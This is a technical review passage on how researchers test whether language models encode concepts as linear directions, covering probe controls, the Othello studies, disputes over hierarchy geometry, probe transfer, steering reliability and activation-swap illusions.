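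Families of directions need a similar safeguard, because a researcher who can choose a new direction for each domain, context and stage of training can fit almost any result. The claim then becomes as hard to refute as the weak version of the hypothesis. Sakata and colleagues avoid this by fitting a rule on some branches of a hierarchy and using it to predict the directions on others. Nabi's result does not yet have a rule that predicts where the direction will point after training.

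The revised hypothesis does not cover every exception. In the puzzle network, "country" and "food" share one axis, so "country" has no subspace of its own, and neither do the positions in the magnitude code. These exceptions count in the hypothesis's favour, because they mean evidence could still refute it. For circles and spirals, the revision keeps additive composition but drops constant displacement. Steering with one fixed vector still depends on constant displacement, as does finding that vector by subtracting one category's average from another's.

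## Testing the claim by reading activations

Most of the evidence for concept directions comes from probes. However, a probe's high accuracy can have explanations other than a concept direction in the model, such as the probe itself learning the task. Researchers try to rule out these explanations through study design and controls.

### A probing study step by step

Suppose a researcher uses pairs such as "The cats sleep." and "The cats sleeps." to test whether a model represents grammaticality along one direction. The researcher must first choose which token's activation to read. At "cats" the two versions are identical, so no probe can tell them apart there. At the verb, a probe might separate them by the ending alone. The full stop is a better choice because the token is the same in both versions, so its activation can differ only through what attention has copied from earlier tokens.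 Lee and colleagues note that some recent probes combine the activations of many tokens. With such probes, the claim is about a whole stretch of text.

The best layer to probe depends on the attribute. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models and found that six scientific topics separated more clearly in deeper layers. Probes for sentiment usually do best in the middle layers. Researchers therefore tend to fit a probe at every layer. They should choose the layer using one set of examples and report its score on another, because in a model with 32 layers, the highest of the 32 scores is partly due to luck.

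The labels must not coincide with a simpler feature of the sentences. If every ungrammatical sentence has a verb ending in "s", the probe can succeed by detecting that ending. Adding "The cat sleeps." and "The cat sleep." removes this shortcut. A sentence is then grammatical when the subject and verb are both singular or both plural. This is the opposite of an exclusive-or, so a linear probe can't succeed by adding up separate signals for the two words.

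A random split into training and test sentences would often put "The cats sleep." in one set and "The cats sleeps." in the other. The probe could then score well or badly because of what it had learned about these words. Separating the members of balanced pairs probably caused the below-chance scores in Marks's experiment with city statements. Keeping all sentences that share a noun or verb in the same set is safer.

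The researcher then fits a linear and a non-linear probe. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the model may store the attribute in a non-linear form, or the probe may have computed it from other attributes that the model stores linearly. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

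| Comparison | What a clear gap suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items and guessing | The probe learned a rule that covers new items | Whether the rule concerns the attribute or something correlated with it |
| Non-linear and linear probe | Some of the information is not in linear form | Whether the model or the probe combined the parts |
| Real and random labels | The probe does more than memorise words | Whether the model uses the attribute |
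| Trained and untrained network | Training made the attribute easier to read | Whether it did so because the attribute was useful |
| Activations and the text alone | The activations contain more than a simple classifier finds in the words | Whether the extra information is the attribute |
| Old and new data | The probe relied on something particular to the old data | Whether the direction, the threshold or the noise changed |

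### Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a 64-square board and turn over the opposing pieces they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer to continue lists of legal moves without ever showing it a board. Non-linear probes could recover the board position from its activations, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against the linear hypothesis.

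In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network, which has 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers. They trained linear probes on up to 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe classified every square as one of three states.

| Method | Accuracy, from lowest to highest layer score |
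|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
| Most common state of the square at that move, without a network | 62% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

"Mine" here means a piece belonging to the player about to move. Black's pieces are "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. This is again the opposite of an exclusive-or, so only the non-linear probe could combine ownership with the turn. The earlier measurement was correct, but it didn't show that the network stored the board non-linearly.

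The figure of 75 per cent also overstates what the linear probe for black and white had learned. Averaged over a whole game, about 47 per cent of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 73 per cent of the time. Empty squares are easy to recognise, and a probe separated them from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy immediately after the first attention step. The linear probe had therefore learned next to nothing about colour. Comparing it with the untrained network hides this, because the 35 per cent accuracy there is lower than the 47 per cent a probe would get by always answering "empty".

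*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and found that the probe worked even in a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Without supervision, they matched the models' features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

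Even when the board can be read from the activations, the network does not always use it to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right set of legal moves increasingly appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares remain. Because probing shows only a correlation, they also changed the activations to test whether the network used the board.

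### Random labels

A powerful enough probe can learn a task that has nothing to do with the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech. They used newspaper sentences in which each word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags correctly in new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

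They ran both tasks on activations from ELMo, a 2018 network that predates most transformers, and called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also learned random tags. Its 71.2 per cent accuracy on them came entirely from words that appear in both the training and test sentences. Splitting the data by word would have reduced that score to roughly chance, so the choice of split and the choice of control are closely related.

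Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because the identity of the word is easier to read there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks for giving "love" the same tag everywhere, although the real word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so it tests a different skill from the one the real task needs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example in which selectivity is misleading. Its method, which extracts the tags through a learned prompt instead of an added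 classifier, scored 74.5 per cent on random tags and about 94 per cent on real ones. Selectivity ranked it worst of the probes compared, while the paper's other test ranked it best. Activations that identify a word already contain the information the control task requires, so success on random tags need not come from the probe alone.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to learn the probe, so a probe that is accurate after 400 sentences scores better than one that needs 40,000 to reach the same accuracy.

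Random labels are still useful when they test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher ranking score than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their success.

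### Why beating chance is not enough

Besides testing a probe, shuffling can test a whole arrangement of vectors. Lee and colleagues describe such a test from *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which used attributes such as gender, age and occupation. The test measured how well the attributes line up with the vectors and how well sums of attribute vectors predict new combinations, then repeated both measurements after randomly reassigning the vectors to the attributes. The real pairings did significantly better than the random ones.

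This follows the logic of a permutation test. If none of 999 random pairings of vectors with attributes fits as well as the real one, the probability of such a good fit by chance is about 1 in 1,000. This result rejects the hypothesis that vectors and attributes are unrelated, but it does not establish that the relation is linear, because many non-linear relations would pass the same test.

A linear readout can pass a significance test even when the code is not linear. If the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6 and placed on an ideal circle, the best linear readout of a day's number explains 66 per cent of the variance, although no single vector leads from each day to the next. With 100 sentences per day, shuffled labels would explain only about 0.3 per cent on average, so a researcher who looked only at the significance level might report a linear code.

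Lee and colleagues raise the further difficulty that the test needs an assumption about what activations would look like without linear structure. If the assumption is a bell-shaped cloud, for example, rejecting it doesn't show that the structure is linear. A more informative test would fit both the linear formula and a specific alternative, such as a rotation, to some of the items and check which predicts the rest better. The size of the remaining error matters more than its distance from chance.

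### The dispute over right angles and simplices

The choice of baseline matters most in a dispute about the right angles that Park and colleagues predict for hierarchies of concepts:

cos(v(animal), v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

They first whiten the output vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector and then stretches and rotates the space until the vocabulary is equally spread in all directions:

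g(y) = Cov^(−1/2)·(u(y) − average)

Golechha and Nandi first objected in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran the published code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They expected words for joy to have negative values along the direction for sadness, but the values were scattered around zero. The nonsense categories also produced right angles and formed simplices, as mammals, birds and fish did. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) then found the same patterns in random, untrained output vectors.

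Their explanation is easiest to follow with as many dimensions as words. Suppose that whitening has made six words exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Take a made-up category of "dog", "France" and "diamond", with "dog" as its only subcategory. The category's vector is the average of its words and the subcategory's vector is "dog" itself:

v(category) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

v(dog) − v(category) = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

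The dot product of these two vectors is zero, as it is for any nested groups of words, even absurd ones. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all of its token vectors perpendicular, but random vectors with that many dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02.

Simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, which practically never happens in 2,048 dimensions. The useful evidence in a plot is whether words left out of the estimate gather at the corners. One reader repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

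One of the paper's authors replied under the first critique that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22. The critics also report an argument from an email exchange with the authors that the theory does not predict opposite directions, because the two concepts can vary independently and some contexts should therefore make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. This argument is convincing, since joy and sadness are both emotions and occur in similar sentences.

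Park and colleagues accepted that they had used too few baselines and added several. The cosine between a category's vector and the step to its subcategory came out as follows:

| Categories | All words used | A separate random 70% of the words for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Real ones from WordNet | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Real ones, with output vectors shuffled among the words | close to 0 | about −0.2 |

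They also replaced each parent category with a random one. This moved the cosine far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. Lee and colleagues rightly reject this inference. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the subtracted vector. Any pair of unrelated vectors in a large space would give this result.

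The comparison in the table is better, and simple arithmetic helps to interpret it. With separate samples, 30 per cent of a subcategory's words are missing from the sample for its parent. If all words were perpendicular and the parent had r times as many words as the subcategory, the cosine would be

−0.3/√(r − 0.4)

This is −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3, so the shuffled vectors behave much as unrelated words should. For real categories the cosine stays near zero because the missing words still have the parent's component. Mammals that the researchers left out of the "animal" sample have, on average, about as large an animal component as those they included. This is a real finding about the model, but the right angle adds little to the earlier result that held-out words score close to 1 on their category's vector.

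On a 2025 conference poster, Golechha and colleagues still argued that random data gives similar results. Two later papers make a special geometry of hierarchy less likely. One of them, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), again found right angles for real hierarchies and not for shuffled ones, but traced them to how often words occur together, so no mechanism specific to hierarchies is needed to explain them.

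*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the estimator of Park and colleagues to activations for texts about mathematical concepts, in two models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The theory requires a cosine of 0 between a parent concept's vector and the difference obtained by subtracting it from the child's vector. The measured cosine was between −0.67 and −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. If the concept vectors are equally long, this means a concept and its parent have a cosine of only about 0.1. The geometry evidently does not carry over to activations in general, although the result does not refute the theorem, which concerns the last layer.

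Many categories have a vector that also fits new words, and this is the only part of the original claim that still stands. The simplices are evidence of something learned only if new words cluster at their corners.

### How well probes transfer

When a probe works on data from a different source, accidental cues are a less likely explanation, since the two sources are less likely to share them. Studies from 2026 give mixed results.

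In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes fitted to one kind of grammatical error often detected other kinds. They were still more accurate on the kind they had been fitted to, by an average of 14.0 per cent at the critical point in the sentence and 6.6 per cent at its end. Different kinds of error seem to share a direction while also having more specific signals, and the shared direction is clearer once the model has read the whole sentence.

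Probes can also transfer in only one direction. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tested probes that predict how many tokens a model has left to write. Probes fitted to natural text beat a constant guess of the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 transfers, while probes fitted to artificial tasks such as counting beat it in 2 of 28. In a counting task, the remaining length can be worked out from the current number, so a probe may learn to detect that number. A researcher who used only counting data could therefore find an accurate probe and be wrong about what it measures.

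*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found a similar result with probes that predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. On essays from the collections they were trained on, the probes reached an average agreement of 0.59 with the official grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They failed on other collections, apparently because they had picked up the language and topic of the essays.

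Probes that predict a model's answer to multiple-choice questions transfer partially to new questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained such probes on a broad exam and tested them on 198 difficult science questions with four options each. They predicted the model's answer correctly 67.8 per cent of the time for DeepSeek's R1 and 50.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Further training on 19 of the new questions changed each figure by at most 0.2 percentage points, but so few examples could hardly have corrected a wrong direction.

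Researchers also test probes on models they weren't fitted to. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. Further training had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the ranking score changed by at most 0.03 on the original set of prompts and 0.05 on another. This result is less alarming than the rotation Nabi found after reinforcement learning, and it fits Ying and colleagues' finding that the ordinary angle between two readouts predicts transfer poorly.

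A probe can transfer consistently without detecting harm itself. On prompts that use alarming words innocently, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in ranking score. On the second set, this lead fell to as little as 0.03 for some models, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A probe that relies on such a cue can still transfer across every model and most datasets, so a transfer test has to include items where the cue and the attribute disagree, such as harmless prompts that sound harmful.

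Moving a probe between models of different sizes takes an extra step, because their activations have different numbers of coordinates. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets but failed at recognising programming languages and human languages. Refitting the probes to the same transferred features restored their accuracy, so the features had transferred and only their weights in the probes had to change.

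## Testing the claim by changing activations

A probe can succeed on a concept that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example. A network receives a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. A probe could read x perfectly from the first coordinate, but changing that coordinate never changes the output.

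Language models can have many such directions. Each feed-forward network in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 intermediate values and compresses them linearly into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on later computation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the larger GPT-2 XL in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on predictions that depended on it.

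### Adding, removing and swapping

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation along it while the model runs and observe the output. Let v be a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + c·v

Removal sets the readout along v to a fixed value m, such as zero or the average:

h′ = h − (v·h − m)·v

A swap takes the readout along v from one input, A, and puts it into the activation of another, B:

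h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v

In the tiny network, an input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. Changing one coordinate at a time gives these outputs:

| Change | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Set to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap in the value from an input of 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Steering has its largest effect along the second coordinate, which is always zero when the network runs normally. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it. Removal and swapping instead identify the third coordinate, which does pass x on.

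Removing a concept requires choosing m and v. If two categories have average readouts of 9 and 11, setting every readout to zero moves all activations far outside their usual range, while setting it to 10 removes only the difference. To see how the choice of v matters, suppose "king" is at (2, 1), "queen" is at (4, 3), and the weights (1, 0) read gender. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, 1) and (0, 3), which are still easy to tell apart. Removing the component along the displacement (2, 2) moves both words to (0.5, −0.5). But it also shortens the plural displacement, (0, 2), from a length of 2 to 1.41, so removing the correct direction can still weaken another concept.

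The usual control for steering is a random vector of equal length, which is easy to outperform. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the relevant readout, so a vector with a cosine of only 0.1 has more than six times its effect. A harder control is the difference between the two category averages after shuffling the labels, rescaled to the same length, because this vector points in a direction in which activations naturally vary. For swaps, a useful control is a pair of inputs with the same value of the concept, since swapping between them should not change the output.

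Researchers also have to measure the model's general ability and any concepts that the intervention should not change. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that steering modestly reduced performance on other tasks.

### How well steering works

Steering along one direction often works on average, as it did when Ravfogel and colleagues added a truth displacement and when Sakata and colleagues swapped one category's direction for another's. An overview by Lee and colleagues lists 2025 studies that found linear representations of political perspective in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and of truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. The overview does not include effect sizes.

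Braun tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, he paired multiple-choice questions with an answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not, and averaged the displacements of 250 such pairs. He then added this average to the activation at layer 13 and measured the log-odds of the answer that showed the behaviour on 500 new questions.

For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the log-odds rose by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, depending on the wording of the prompts for the pairs. That is enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to between 89 and 96 per cent. Even for these behaviours, 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of answers moved the wrong way. Across all 36 behaviours, about a third of answers did, with a range from 3 to 50 per cent.

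A vector can have a positive average effect and still fail on many questions, because the answer that shows the behaviour is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B". Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the behaviour but also adds 2 to the log-odds of "A". The total effect on the behaviour is +3 when "A" shows it and −1 when "B" does. If the letters are balanced, the average is +1, but the vector makes the behaviour less likely on half of the questions. Braun cites earlier work that found a preference for particular answer tokens explains part of the unreliability.

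This also means that a fixed linear readout after layer 13 is not enough to steer a behaviour in such a test, because the added vector would then always favour the same letter. Later layers must combine the vector with information about which letter stands for the behaviour.

### What predicts steering failure

Braun's first predictor is the agreement among the individual displacements, measured as their average cosine with the steering vector s, which is their mean. If all the displacements have the same length L,

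average cosine = |s| / L

An average cosine of 0.5 therefore means that the steering vector is half as long as the displacements it averages, because much of each displacement is cancelled by the others. The displacements pointed in similar directions for the most steerable behaviours, but for the least steerable ones many were scattered or perpendicular to the average.

His second predictor is the distance between the two categories along the steering vector, divided by their typical standard deviation:

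d′ = Δ/σ

The separation between categories, d′, determines the error rate of a readout with normal noise, which is Φ(−d′/2). The categories were clearly separate for the most steerable behaviours and overlapped for the least steerable ones.

Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of answers that moved the wrong way. Significance is a weak standard with only 36 behaviours, because a correlation of about 0.33 is enough at the 5 per cent level. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio, a related measure, had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability across six models.

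Part of the relationship may come from the length of the steering vectors. The more steerable behaviours had longer individual displacements, and closer agreement in direction makes their average longer still. Braun added each average at its full length, which changed the activations more for these behaviours. Repeating the comparison with steering vectors of equal length would show how much of the effect depends on direction.

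Agreement also seems to be more a symptom of steerability than a cause. Prompts that instructed the model to show or avoid the behaviour gave displacements that agreed much more closely. For most behaviours, the average displacement over only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the average over 500. Yet these prompts did not steer better than the others, possibly because much of what their displacements shared was the contrast between the instructions.

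The steering vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Changing the prompts, like adding more pairs, is therefore unlikely to make steering reliable for the difficult behaviours. Because nearly perpendicular vectors had similar effects, it is also hard to call any one of them the model's own direction for a behaviour. Braun and colleagues caution that these results come from one model and multiple-choice questions.

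### Can a swap use a pathway that is normally inactive?

Swaps look like a stricter test than steering, because the inserted value comes from a real input. Makelov and colleagues showed that they can still mislead. In their tiny network, take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the coordinate that has no effect with the one that never varies. Swapping from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives

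(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), with output 2·2 + 1 = 5

The swap produces the same output as replacing the third coordinate would. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and transfers it to the second, which is normally inactive.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention components in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that attention components in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward network of layer 8 lies between these two groups and seemed to contribute little.

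Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which fits a direction or subspace by gradient descent so that swapping activations along it changes the model's answer in the desired way. Without any swap, the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one averaged about 3.5.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediate values of the feed-forward network | −8% | 0% |
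| One fitted direction in those values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the network's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One fitted direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all the intermediate values slightly favoured the right name, so this network does not normally pass on the position. But replacing only the values along one direction within it removed almost half of the log-odds. Most of this effect disappeared when they left out the part of the direction that has no effect of its own. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction in the activation after layer 8 passed the same check, and they accept it as a faithful representation of position.

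Wu and colleagues replied that the check also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, the part of the third coordinate's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Putting this shorter vector in the swap formula changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, although everyone agrees that the third coordinate passes x on. This objection depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. When rescaled to length 1, the vector gives the full output of 5, but so does the corresponding part of the mixed direction. Because the tiny network has only one output, the check cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones there at either length. GPT-2's feed-forward network has 768 outputs, which makes the check more informative.

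Their objection to the measurements is stronger. They argue that flipping 4.2 per cent of answers should count as finding nothing, given that their own swaps in another model succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. They also point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50 per cent reduction in log-odds. This example hardly applies to average log-odds of 3.5, where a 46.7 per cent reduction takes the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with this effect would together change the answer.

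In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may only return the answer it was fitted to. They insist on fitting each direction to many examples and testing it on separate ones.

The two groups disagree more about the meaning of "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they also found that the position was represented mainly in the activation after layer 8, where 70 per cent of swaps succeeded, and hardly at all in the feed-forward network. They regard unexpected pathways as facts about how the network represents information.

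Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that steering with average displacements, rebuilding activations with sparse autoencoders and swapping fitted subspaces all produce activations outside the natural range. Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. In the tiny network, an input of 5 naturally gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5), which is unnatural only in a coordinate that the output ignores. The mixed swap gives (3, 2, 1), which activates a coordinate that is otherwise always zero. Both swaps show how to control the output, but only the first shows how the network normally computes it.

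When fitting the subspace, Grant and colleagues also added a penalty for swapped activations that differ from natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the difference without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. The penalty makes inactive pathways less likely to interfere, but it cannot rule out interference.

### Do non-linear maps make the test trivial?

A more general swap first converts activations into new coordinates with a reversible map φ, exchanges some of these coordinates, and converts the result back:

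h_B′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_B), with some coordinates taken from φ(h_A))

Distributed alignment search normally restricts φ to rotations and reflections, which are linear. Some concepts are encoded non-linearly, which raises the question of what happens without this restriction.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test becomes trivial when φ is unrestricted, because swaps can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every input produces a different activation, that every answer is reachable from each layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Because each input has its own activation, φ can identify the input as a lookup table would. After the exchange, φ⁻¹ can return whichever activation makes the network give the required answer, so the map performs the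 computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but the experiments also tested networks that could not. They fitted maps to Pythia models on the same kind of names task, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent swap accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

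This pattern favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they have no formal argument for preferring them. Linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. Requiring linearity would also miss real non-linear codes, such as the magnitude code in small recurrent networks.

The opposing view is that whether a system implements an algorithm has always depended on a choice of maps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar triviality arguments in 1988 and 1992 against loose definitions of what it takes for a physical system to compute something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds the choice of maps into its definition and argues that it should depend on what an explanation is for. In one of its examples, a small network compares two pairs of objects. Researchers could not match the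 expected algorithm to groups of individual neurons, but a modest map, a rotation of the coordinates, was enough to reveal it.

The theorem is a serious objection to unrestricted maps but a weak one to linear maps tested on new data, because it proves only that a perfect map exists. A map fitted to some examples may still fail on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names absent from the training data, accuracy was low. A study that uses a flexible map should therefore report its accuracy on new kinds of input and on an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, its success is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

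### What a combined study would have to show

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must contain information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Testing these conditions for, say, the truth of statements about cities at one layer of one model requires a demanding set of experiments.

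If the information is in linear form, a readout should classify statements about new cities, including negated ones, better than a classifier that uses only the words. The stronger claim, that the displacement from false to true statements is constant, also requires the individual displacements to be close to their average.

If the model uses the direction, adding the displacement should make it treat more statements as true. The effect should be larger than that of equally long vectors from shuffled labels, and unrelated answers should change little. The study should report the share of answers that move the wrong way as well as the average change. Removing the component along the direction should damage tasks that depend on truth more than other tasks. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence against use, because models can have backup components that become active only when others fail, as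 Makelov and colleagues note. Swapping the component between statements should work on new pairs, and the part of the direction that affects the output should already differ between true and false statements when the model runs normally.

Testing for misrepresentation requires cases in which the model is wrong. If the model treats "The city of Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, the readout should also classify it as true, and moving the activation to the false side should correct the model's answer. If the readout instead classifies the statement as false while the model answers that it is true, the readout has found information about truth that the model isn't using for that answer.
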